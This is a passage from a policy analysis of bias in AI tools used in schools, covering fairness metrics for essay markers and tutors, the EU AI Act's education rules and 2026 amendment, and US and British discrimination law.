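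A supplier can meet a badly drafted limit without treating anyone better. If the rule limits only the gap in false-fail rates, the supplier in the example could close it by wrongly failing 40 more good essays from group A, which would bring both groups to about 15%. The rule therefore needs a ceiling on false fails as well. The supplier could meet that ceiling by passing every essay, so the rule must also limit how many weak essays the tool passes. An impact ratio is even easier to satisfy. The tool could pass any 70 more essays from group B, however poor, and reach a ratio of exactly 1 without correcting any of the 55 false fails.

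In June 2026 the Justice Department raised a related objection, advising the EEOC that the employment guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. This objection is strongest against the impact ratio, which a supplier can satisfy by adjusting pass rates for each group. A limit on false fails is less open to it because a supplier can meet the limit by marking good essays correctly.

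Testing specialists also dislike automatic cut-offs. ETS treats thresholds as checkpoints in a wider decision. It describes a testing programme that used a tool to mark two essay questions, where the tool's marks for one ethnic group differed from human marks by 0.12 and 0.145. The programme kept the first question because the group was small and reviewers found nothing unfair in it. It dropped the second because the group was large, the wording looked troublesome and the effect on students' scores was substantial. Those decisions were sensible, but a supplier with the same freedom could explain away every bad result. One compromise is to treat any result over the limit as a breach unless someone independent of the supplier accepts written reasons for an exception.

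A duty to follow a process requires the supplier to test, document and correct. ETS's guide describes much of what to document, including which groups the developer compared and why, which analyses it ran, and the smallest sample it would accept. This kind of rule suits new uses where nobody has yet found a defensible limit. The supplier bears most of the cost, but the regulator needs staff who can tell a good report from a bad one. A supplier could run a token test, write a polished report, make a trivial change and still comply in full, as it could under England's call for "sufficient" testing.

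The duty to correct is firmer when the rule defines what counts as a correction. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models often marked grammar and conventions more harshly than humans did, and by a stable amount. It proposes measuring that error on a small set of human-marked essays and adjusting the marks, without retraining the model. A rule could require the supplier to make such an adjustment and then show, on essays it has not used before, that the gap between first- and second-language writers has closed. The second step is essential because adding half a mark for grammar to every essay would correct the average but leave that gap unchanged.

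A duty to disclose is the easiest requirement for a rule-maker to set, because there is no threshold to defend. New York City's hiring rule is the clearest example. Employers may use a scoring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish the impact ratios. The rule sets no minimum ratio. In one illustration from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, and that ratio would not bar the employer from using it under the rule.

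The definitions in that rule would also leave gaps if a school authority copied them. The rule covers a tool only when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A marking supplier could claim to fall outside it because its marks are only suggestions to the teacher. An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although the published summary must still give that group's size and rate. In an audit of 5,000 essays, this could leave out the ratio for any group with fewer than 100 writers, which might well include blind or deaf students. Disclosure also works only if readers can act on it, and a school student, unlike a district, cannot buy another tool.

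Knox argues for the strictest approach, which would bar districts from buying any tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children until it passes a bias test. Districts would add the test to the privacy checks that most of them already make. This could work for marking tools and detectors, whose errors an evaluator can count, if the rule also states how large a gap counts as a failure. The best rule for those tools would probably set a limit on outcomes, require retesting after any correction, and require publication of the results. Knox's proposal is harder to apply to tutors and feedback tools.

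### Feedback and tutoring

A comment on an essay has no pass rate, so the rule has to define what makes one comment worse than another. Teachers can judge this in a paired test if they don't know which student description led to which comment. They might rate whether each comment identifies a real weakness, is correct, and gives the student something to do next.

Zhao and colleagues show that such ratings can be consistent. Their annotators saw only the transcripts, without knowing which tutor was speaking or how the researchers had described the student to it. Before discussing their ratings, they agreed at 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is complete agreement. The language model that rated the full set of dialogues agreed with them at 0.79 to 1.00. A few hundred human ratings can therefore check a model that rates thousands of exchanges. But an earlier benchmark they cite found that models often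 judge finer points of teaching unreliably, so the human check should be repeated whenever the rating model changes.

Blind rating fails when a comment reveals the student's group, as GPT-3.5's remark about young Black leaders did. Reviewers can count such remarks separately. A requirement could also forbid a feedback tool from mentioning a student's race, sex or disability unless the student has raised it.

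Software can also compare the wording. Zhao and colleagues counted the tutor's turns, the words in each turn, the share of turns that contained a question, and the ratio of the tutor's words to the student's. Du and colleagues counted phrases that leave the student a choice, such as "you could explore", and phrases that command, such as "you must". They subtracted the second count from the first and divided by the total number of words. Such measures are easy to compute and give the same result every time. But a longer comment is not necessarily a better one, and a supplier could raise its score by adding "you could" to every sentence. The measures work best for choosing which tools to send to teachers for blind rating.

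Checking many measures at once can produce false violations. Zhao and colleagues used nine measures, four student characteristics and three subjects, which makes at least 108 comparisons for each tutor. They recorded a violation wherever the 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the gap, excluded zero. By that standard, a perfectly fair tutor would show about five violations by chance. A workable rule would fail a tutor only when a gap exceeds a stated size, such as the 0.10 they treat as meaningful, and reappears on new questions.

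### What the tool may know about the student

The simplest requirement to check is a limit on the information that the tool receives. A marking tool does not need a student's name, sex, race, first language or disability to apply a mark scheme, and an inspector can read the requests that the supplier's software sends to the model to check for these details. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) compared two versions of a marker that differed only in whether the model also received students' demographic data. Adding the data raised marks more for some groups than for others. An undeserved high mark can also harm students by hiding their need for help.

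A model can infer a student's background even when nobody states it. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which essay-scoring models picked up demographic cues from writing style alone. In Du and colleagues' experiments, gendered words inside the essay affected more models than a stated gender did. A ban on group labels therefore cannot replace testing, and the tests must vary more than names. Knox wants evaluators to also change the background and speech patterns that the writing signals. This is right in principle but difficult, because changing the dialect can also change the quality of the argument. A teacher should therefore confirm that the original and altered essays deserve the same mark.

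The main objection to hiding group information is that good teaching adapts to the student. A dyslexic student may need short sentences, a blind student cannot follow an instruction to "look at the diagram", and a newly arrived student may need key terms in two languages. Without this information, a tool will treat them identically and serve them badly.

The tool should receive the student's needs without the diagnosis. For example, the student or a teacher can switch on "use short sentences" or "describe all images". These settings should change how the tool presents its advice, but not the mark or the substance of the advice. This guards against the loss of advice on reasoning that Tan and colleagues' study pointed to.

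Giving the tool settings such as "use short sentences" instead of a diagnosis does not work in every case. A model may treat the setting as a sign of disability and give the student less demanding work, so the supplier should run the paired test on settings as well as labels. If a student needs teaching methods designed for a particular condition, a specialist teacher could decide that the tool should be given the diagnosis, and record why. The institution can keep the group information needed for testing outside the tool and share it with the auditor under strict conditions.

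### Which ethical standards can be checked

Rule-makers also set standards other than fairness. These differ in how an inspector can check them. For most, an inspector can test some parts and check others by reading documents, but must use judgement for the rest.

| Standard | By testing | By documents | Only by judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Whether the tool tells students that it is a machine | Whether the supplier states the tool's purpose and publishes its evidence | Whether the evidence justifies the claims |
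| Human oversight | How many planted errors teachers catch | Who may overturn a result, and the log of changes | Whether teachers feel free to disagree with the tool |
| Privacy | What personal data the software sends out | Contracts and deletion records | Whether the benefit justifies collecting the data |
| No manipulation | Banned phrases, or pressure to keep chatting | What the supplier designs the tool to maximise | When warmth becomes exploitation |
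| Protection of learning | How often a tutor gives the answer before the student has tried | The teaching method that the supplier says it follows | Which thinking students should do for themselves |

Lawmakers tend to start with duties in the first two columns, as several of Knox's American examples show. California requires chatbots to tell children that they are using AI and to remind them to take breaks. New York State requires them to detect expressions of suicidal thinking and refer the user to crisis services. An inspector can check the rules in both states by holding scripted conversations with the chatbot. Oklahoma requires an educator to review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom, and bars schools from using AI as the primary basis for a grade. An inspector would check those rules mainly by reading policies and logs.

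A log can record that a teacher approved 200 marks without showing that the approval took 40 seconds. An inspector can test the review by planting plainly wrong marks, with the school's agreement, and counting how many the teacher corrects before students see them. If the teacher misses most of them, the school does not have human oversight, even if its policy requires it.

Some fairness questions will still require judgement. Knox proposes that evaluators examine which stereotypes a tool repeats and whose history it tells in full, and that tools that fail be disqualified. Two honest panels could disagree about the same history lesson. If a contract depends on such a judgement, the rule should name the panel, require its criteria and examples to be published in advance, and let the supplier appeal.

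## Binding AI law: the EU AI Act's rules for education

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets binding rules for AI across the European Union and treats several uses in education as high-risk. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 but takes effect in stages, and the duties for high-risk uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system in its work. For the tool that marks geography essays, the supplier is the provider and the school is the deployer. The Act applies to any supplier that sells to schools in the EU, wherever it is based.

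### Which uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, gives examples of systems that do and do not fall under each use.

| Use listed in Annex III | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission, or assigning students to institutions or programmes | Software that evaluates applications | A chatbot that explains the admission requirements |
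| Evaluating learning outcomes | A tool that proposes grades for tests that count towards a final result | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the student uses |
| Assessing the level of education a student will receive | A placement test that puts new students in beginner or advanced classes | A tool that suggests courses to students from their stated interests |
| Monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests | Software that tracks exam candidates' faces, typing and screens | A plagiarism check on homework |

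Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents, not on whether a person takes the final decision. The marking tool in the Commission's high-risk example only proposes grades, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by calling its marks suggestions, though a similar claim could work under New York City's hiring rule.

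The Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it sets a final grade or an intermediate grade that counts toward one, but generally not if it helps a student learn by commenting on drafts or adjusting the difficulty of exercises. The high-risk category therefore generally leaves out feedback tools and tutors, whose unequal treatment of students researchers have measured most closely. It probably also leaves out most AI detectors. The monitoring category covers supervised tests, and the Commission excludes plagiarism checks on essays because they happen after the student has handed in the work. The Commission does not mention AI detectors, but the same reasoning applies to them, even though a student falsely accused over coursework can lose their degree.

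Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, on the ground that they do not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given.
- It improves finished human work, such as by checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous questions.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher who suddenly marks one group more harshly, and leaves a person to review them.
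- It prepares for an assessment, such as by translating and indexing application documents.

The provider decides for itself whether its tool qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its assessment before selling the tool and register the tool in an EU database. The database entry must state which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but since July 2026 it no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons, so schools cannot look them up there. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The exemption is never available for profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as ability or likely behaviour. The Commission expects AI systems used in education to do this often.

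The Act also bans selling or using AI systems that infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This includes software that reads frustration or anxiety from students' faces in class. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it probably does not cover a chatbot that guesses a student's mood from typed messages.

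### What the supplier must do

If the geography marker's scores count towards final grades, its supplier must run a process for finding and reducing risks for as long as the tool is on the market. The supplier must also examine its data for biases that could harm students' fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must represent the students on whom schools will use the tool.

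These data rules are hard to apply to a tool that runs on another company's model, because the tool's supplier did not choose the training data. Where development involves no training, the Act applies the rules only to the test data. A supplier that only writes instructions for the model could therefore argue that it needs to check only its test essays. Even that check would help if the test set included enough second-language writers.

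The supplier must also write technical documentation covering the tool's accuracy for particular groups of people and the measures used to look for discriminatory effects. The tool must keep logs automatically. The instructions for the school must state how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. This is the part of the Act most useful to a buyer, because one who wants results by group can ask for a document that the supplier should already have.

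The supplier must also design the tool so that a teacher can understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, and override it. The tool must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not say how large a gap between groups is too large or which fairness measure to use. A supplier could therefore report whichever measure makes its tool look fairest, and a regulator would have to argue that other measures matter.

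No outsider has to check any of this before the tool goes on sale. The supplier reviews its own quality procedures, compares its documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the product matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the tool. Biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can need an outside assessor, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. A CE mark on an essay-marking tool is therefore the supplier's own statement, like Teachmate's table of compliance with the English standards, except that the supplier can be fined if it is false.

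### What the school must do, and what a student can ask

The school must follow the supplier's instructions and assign supervision to people with the training and authority to do it. It must monitor the tool, tell the supplier about risks, stop using the tool if it appears dangerous, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell students if it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

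Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using the tool. The Act's preamble names education among these public services, so many private schools are likely to be covered. The assessment describes how and how often the institution will use the tool, who it will affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it, and how people can complain. The institution sends the result to the national authority. Institutions can reuse parts of any data protection assessment they have already written, and the Commission's AI Office has to supply a questionnaire. The assessment requires no bias test, so a school could complete it by listing discrimination as a risk and promising to watch for it.

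A student can ask the school to explain the tool's role in a decision and the main reasons for the result. The decision must have legal effects or affect the student to a similar degree. A final grade might qualify, but a single essay mark probably would not. An explanation could show that the tool proposed 11 and the teacher accepted it within seconds. It would not show that a classmate got 14 for the same geography content, so explanations can expose poor supervision but seldom bias. The July 2026 amendment did not explicitly postpone this right, but the right depends on the high-risk classification, so students probably can't use it before December 2027.

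### Four tools

A lesson planner that writes worksheets, slides and quizzes is outside Annex III because it doesn't evaluate students. The high-risk rules don't apply even if it fills history worksheets with stereotypes. The planner becomes high-risk if it marks the quizzes and the marks count toward a final grade, or if it sorts a class into ability groups that then follow different courses.

An AI tutor that chooses a student's next unit is the hardest system to classify, because the European Commission's draft guidelines conflict. One paragraph puts adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of course material outside the high-risk category. Others describe steering a student towards remedial modules as a use of evaluation, and treat a system as high-risk if it determines the best module for a student to take next. The most sensible reading is that the classification depends on the consequences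 for the student. A tutor that gives extra practice on fractions before moving on, in a course that everyone completes, is probably not high-risk. A tutor that keeps one student in basic algebra while others go on to the advanced course assesses the level of education that the student will receive, which is a high-risk use. It would also evaluate the student's ability from personal data, so it could not use the Article 6(3) exemption.

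An AI tool that marks essays is high-risk if its marks count towards students' grades. The Act's exemption does not apply, because scoring an essay is more than a narrow procedural task and recommending a mark for it is more than preparation. The tool is not high-risk if students use it only for practice. A product's label does not determine its classification. For example, the Commission classes a learning assistant as high-risk when teachers use its end-of-unit reports to help decide grades.

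When a teacher uses a general chatbot to mark essays, the legal duties of the school and the chatbot's maker depend on how the maker presents the product. If the maker promotes it for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude marking, the European Commission regards the chatbot itself as high-risk. The maker then has the duties of a provider, and the school has only those of a deployer. Ruling out marking in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows teachers grading with the product.

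If the maker has clearly ruled out such uses in all its materials, a school that goes ahead with them takes over the provider's duties, because Article 25 of the Act gives those duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The school would have to test for bias, write technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity for a model that it cannot inspect. The original maker normally has to help a new provider with documents, known weaknesses and technical access, but not when it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Few schools could meet these duties, so the rule works almost like a ban on using such systems for marks that count.

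According to the European Commission's *Article 25* summary, an institution also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A university that builds its own marking tool on another company's model is a provider from the start. It is less clear whether a school becomes a provider when one teacher pastes essays into a chatbot without permission. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on Article 25, and until then an institution would be wise to state in writing which tools staff may use for marks that count.

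All four answers could change. The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It moved them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed to link the start to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. The main dates for education are now these:

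- 2 February 2025: the ban on inferring students' emotions began. So did a duty on suppliers and institutions to build their staff's understanding of AI, which the amendment has since weakened by dropping any required level.
- 2 August 2025: developers of general-purpose models had to start giving documentation to companies that build on their models.
- 2 August 2026: chatbots had to start telling users that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. COBALT, a law firm, stresses that the amendment did not delay this duty.
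- 2 December 2026: generative systems that were already on sale before August had to start marking their output in a form that software can detect.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk duties begin.
- 2 August 2030: older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply.

The treatment of older systems could matter more than the delay. If a supplier puts an essay marker on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Further copies of the same type and model are also exempt, so the supplier could still sell the unchanged tool to new schools in 2029. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, when pupils who are fourteen this autumn will be finishing school. That deadline should cover many state schools, although the Act does not define which schools count as public authorities.

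Few generative tools stay unchanged for long, because developers retire old models and suppliers move to new ones. If replacing the model counts as a significant change of design, most marking tools will lose their exemption within a year or two. If it doesn't, tools sold to private schools could stay exempt indefinitely. The AI Office is working on guidelines about substantial modification, and their treatment of replaced models will determine how much of the market the Act covers.

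The amendment also made it easier to look for bias. EU data protection law gives special protection to information such as ethnic origin, religion and health, including disability. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use this information to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends that permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, so it now covers a school checking its marking tool and a supplier checking its feedback tool. It already applies, so suppliers have more than a year to test before the high-risk duties start.

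An organisation that uses specially protected data to find and correct bias must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the protected data, restrict access to it, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. It may not let other parties see the data, which is a problem in education because the school holds the disability records and the supplier holds the marks from every customer. The safest course is probably for the supplier to return the marks and the school to make the comparison, but a single school may have too few disabled students for a reliable result. First language and sex are not specially protected categories, so checking the gap between the two geography essays should be easier, unless a student's language reveals ethnic origin.

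### Was the delay justified?

In the amendment's preamble, the legislators gave two practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards explaining how suppliers should comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise suppliers. Starting on time would therefore have raised costs and led to different interpretations in different countries. The Commission's guidelines on classification were also late. They were due by 2 February 2026 but reached only draft form in May. Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules* reports that Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings at the time of the approval, also defended the change as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

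Opponents argued that people would go without protection in the meantime. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, reports that a coalition of 127 civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission to abandon the changes. It also cites a warning from the campaign group Finance Watch that someone refused a loan by a biased model might never learn of the bias or be able to challenge it. A student marked down by a biased tool might face much the same problem.

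For education, the case for delay is weaker than the preamble suggests. Suppliers of marking tools assess themselves, so they did not need to wait for approved assessors. The standards are also only one way to comply, and a supplier can compare its tool's false-fail rates or run a paired test without them. The lack of supervisors is a better reason for delay, because honest suppliers would have paid to comply while others ignored the rules. But the legislators could have postponed only the fines and kept the duties to test and document. The postponement also gave suppliers 16 more months to put tools on the market under the lighter terms for older systems.

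### Can anyone enforce it?

To be enforceable, a rule needs a named party responsible for it, a requirement that can be checked, someone able to check it, and a consequence for breach. The Act does well on the first because it names the party responsible for each duty. It also requires the supplier and the model developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs. England's standards leave a small supplier to vouch for a large developer's model without any such help. The Act's main uncertainty concerns general chatbots, because a change in the maker's marketing can shift the whole burden of compliance onto a school.

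An inspector can establish that a supplier has no bias test on file, or that a school has not assigned anyone to supervise a tool. It is harder to establish that a three-mark gap between groups is a breach, because the Act sets no figure for an unacceptable gap. The inspector would have to show that the supplier's steps to reduce it were not suitable. Future technical standards may supply some of the missing detail.

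National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, will check most educational tools and all schools. They can demand a supplier's documentation and test data, and equality bodies can obtain documents through them. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. The AI Office alone supervises companies that build systems on their own models, such as a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model. A national authority that suspects such a chatbot of marking unfairly must therefore refer the case to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. The legal rights of access are good, but national authorities were set up late, which was one of the reasons for the delay, and few are likely to start with expertise in marking essays.

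Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summary lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The higher of the two figures normally applies, but smaller companies face the lower one. A supplier with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for selling a marking tool without testing it for bias. Authorities can also order a supplier to correct a tool or withdraw it from sale, which might cost a small company more than the fine.

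Public schools and universities may face no fines under the Act, because each member state decides to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. A state university could therefore be fined for ignoring its supervision duties in one country but not in another.

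## Using discrimination law against a biased tool

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk tools begin in December 2027, but American and British discrimination law already applies to the tools that schools use. These laws predate generative AI, but they govern how an institution treats its students, whatever equipment it uses. When a school adopts a tool's marks, they legally become the school's own. A student can therefore act now, but usually only against the institution, because these laws rarely apply to the supplier.

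### Whom the US laws bind

Four federal laws matter most. The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from November 2024 that the department has since withdrawn, describes their reach:

- Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money.
- Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 bans sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money.
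- Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bans disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.
- Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans disability discrimination by state and local governments, with or without federal money.

Nearly every public school district and most universities take federal money, so the first three laws apply to them. A company that sells them software is usually a contractor, not a recipient of federal funds, so those laws don't apply to it. The department's regulations also forbid a school to discriminate through a contract, so a school can't defend a biased mark by saying that the supplier's software chose it.

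Employment law can extend further, to a tool's supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue claims against the supplier as the employers' agent. But the employment statute expressly covers employers' agents, and Title VI has no such wording.

### Intent and effect

A school discriminates intentionally when it treats a student worse because of her race, sex or disability. A biased marking tool nearly always causes disparate impact instead, because nobody at the school intends it to give second-language writers lower marks.

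Until July 2026, the Education Department's Title VI regulations prohibited both. According to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the department's Office for Civil Rights asked whether a practice disproportionately affected students of a particular race or national origin. If it did, the school had to show that the practice was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. A school using the geography marker might have argued that it saved teachers' time. The office could have replied that a different tool, or a teacher's check on the marks, would save nearly as much time with a smaller gap.

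Students could not make that argument in court themselves. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, and that private people cannot sue to enforce an agency's rules against disparate impact. After that, only the government could enforce those rules.

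Intent is hard to prove against a school that merely bought a biased tool. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker must have acted because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of knowing about it. A principal who learns that a tool marks down immigrants and keeps it to save money has behaved badly but may not have discriminated intentionally. Statistics showing unequal results remain important evidence in cases about intent, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* points out. They are more persuasive if the school also ignored complaints from one group while correcting the same errors for another.

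### The federal retreat of 2026

On 24 July 2026 the department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect. The Justice Department had made the same change to its own regulations in December 2025. The Office for Civil Rights will no longer act on a complaint that rests only on a practice's unequal results.

In *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), the U.S. Department of Education cites the original meaning of Title VI, constitutional concerns, confusion, and the cost of compliance among its reasons. The statutory argument is strong, because the court in *Sandoval* called it "beyond dispute" that Title VI covers only intentional discrimination. But according to Walsh and Sawchuk's *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (2026), the court also assumed, without deciding, that the disparate-impact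 rules were valid.

The U.S. Department of Education also argued in its press release that the old rules let "demographic data alone" prove a violation and so pushed schools into racial balancing. This overstates how the rules worked, since a school could defend a practice by showing it was necessary. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the Office for Civil Rights under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk that the office sometimes found no unjustified impact. The concern about balancing is also weaker for a school that compares false-fail rates instead of pass rates.

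Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the change in a joint statement, *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). They argued that discrimination is not always explicit, and objected that the public had no chance to comment. The department relied on an exemption for rules about grants and contracts, and Nixon Peabody expects opponents to challenge that in court. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, who used to work in the Office for Civil Rights, told Walsh and Sawchuk that the old rules made districts careful even when nobody was enforcing them. The main loss for AI tools is probably this caution, because fear of an investigation gave districts a reason to ask suppliers for results by group, and the federal government has now removed much of that reason.

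Federal enforcement had weakened before the rules changed. *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026) describes a complaint that Denver's schools were disproportionately removing Black boys with disabilities from class. The federal investigation began in 2021 and stalled after President Trump returned to office in 2025. Colorado's authorities received the same complaint, found violations of civil rights law and ordered new training. The department has also told schools in writing not to consider race when they set discipline policies, even if one group is suspended more often. If a school finds that AI-written behaviour plans are harsher on Black students, it should change the prompts or drop the tool, because softening the plans only for those students would risk a federal complaint.

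### The withdrawn guidance on AI

In the autumn of 2026 the government also withdrew documents that explained the law. The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reports in November that the seven included protections for English learners. On 3 December the Education Department rescinded 118 more, and Klein's *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026) reports that one was the 2024 guide to AI. The department's copy of that guide already carried a notice of rescission in April 2026, so the December list may have confirmed an earlier withdrawal.

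The department called the documents "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary". A January 2025 executive order requires agencies to scrap ten rules or guidance documents for each new one. *ED Rescinds "Outdated" Guidance Docs* (Knott, 2026) reports that Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote that the backlog was burdensome and often contradictory. Her complaint may be fair for a collection that goes back to 1979, but it fits poorly with an AI guide that was barely two years old.

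The guide contained 21 hypothetical cases that could justify an investigation. In one, a teacher runs book reports through a free AI detector that often misjudges non-native writers. It flags the only two English learners in the class, who had not used AI. The teacher fails them both, and the principal believes the detector over the students. In another, a university's exam-monitoring software flags a student whose vision impairment affects her eye movements, and the university threatens to expel her. In a third, software recommends punishments based on past discipline records. The principal defends it because it is not given students' race, although the records reflect years of harsher treatment of Black students.

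None of these cases depended on disparate impact. In the detector example, the department argued that schools must let English learners take part equally and meaningfully in lessons. In the punishment software example, it argued that the school might be treating Black students differently from similar classmates. The guide stated that it created no new legal duties, so its withdrawal leaves the statutes as they were. However, McMahon's letter says that the department "will no longer rely on" the rescinded documents for its enforcement position. A parent who once could have shown a principal the detector example must now argue from the statute.

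### What remains enforceable in the United States

Intentional discrimination is still illegal under all the federal discrimination laws, and schools must keep compliance data and give it to the department on request. A student's other protections depend on the group she belongs to and the state she lives in.

Disabled students have the strongest federal claims, because a school must make reasonable changes for the individual student. A student whose dictation software triggers an AI detector can ask for a different check on her work without statistics about other disabled students. The July rule did not touch Section 504 or the Americans with Disabilities Act. In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that students suing schools under these two laws need not meet a tougher standard than other disabled people. Complaints to the Office for Civil Rights may still become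 less useful. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) reports plans to change how the office evaluates, dismisses and investigates complaints about race, sex and disability.

English learners in public schools can also sue under the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974, which requires school authorities to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers. They do not have to prove intent to discriminate.

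State civil rights laws can cover disparate impact too. Nixon Peabody names California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where institutions face continuing obligations. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 is especially useful because it bars public bodies from using methods that have a discriminatory effect by race, national origin or gender, and lets the people harmed sue, restoring a right that *Sandoval* took away.

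### State laws on AI decisions

Several states have also passed laws aimed at AI itself. Colorado passed the first broad one, SB 24-205, in 2024. It would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including those about educational enrolment and opportunity. It would have bound suppliers directly, which the older laws seldom do. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with SB 26-189, which is due to start on 1 January 2027.

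The new Colorado law drops the duty of care. It requires notice that an automated system is in use, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, and a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A rejected university applicant might use these rights, but a single essay mark probably isn't important enough to trigger them.

Other states' laws do not affect most classroom marking. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will give people rights over automated decisions on admission, qualifications, suspension and expulsion, but they apply to businesses, not public schools. Texas has banned AI systems built or used with intent to discriminate since January 2026, but under its law disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Oklahoma's ban on using AI as the primary basis for a grade is narrower but would help the geography student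 more, since she would not have to prove bias.

The federal government has tried to override such laws, with limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's original law, set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado, weeks before the legislature replaced the law. The order cannot itself override a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. It also asks Congress not to override state laws on child safety or on governments' purchase and use of AI, so many rules for public schools might remain even if Congress acts.

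### Britain's Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination by schools, colleges, universities and exam boards in England, Wales and Scotland. A practice is unlawful if it applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at that disadvantage, and is not a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Race, which includes nationality and ethnic or national origin, is a protected characteristic. First language is not, so a second-language writer must connect the disadvantage to her origin.

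A claimant does not have to explain why a practice disadvantages her group, which matters when nobody can inspect how the software works. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a test required for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court ruled that the claimants did not have to prove the reason. The employer could still defend the test as justified, or show that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason.

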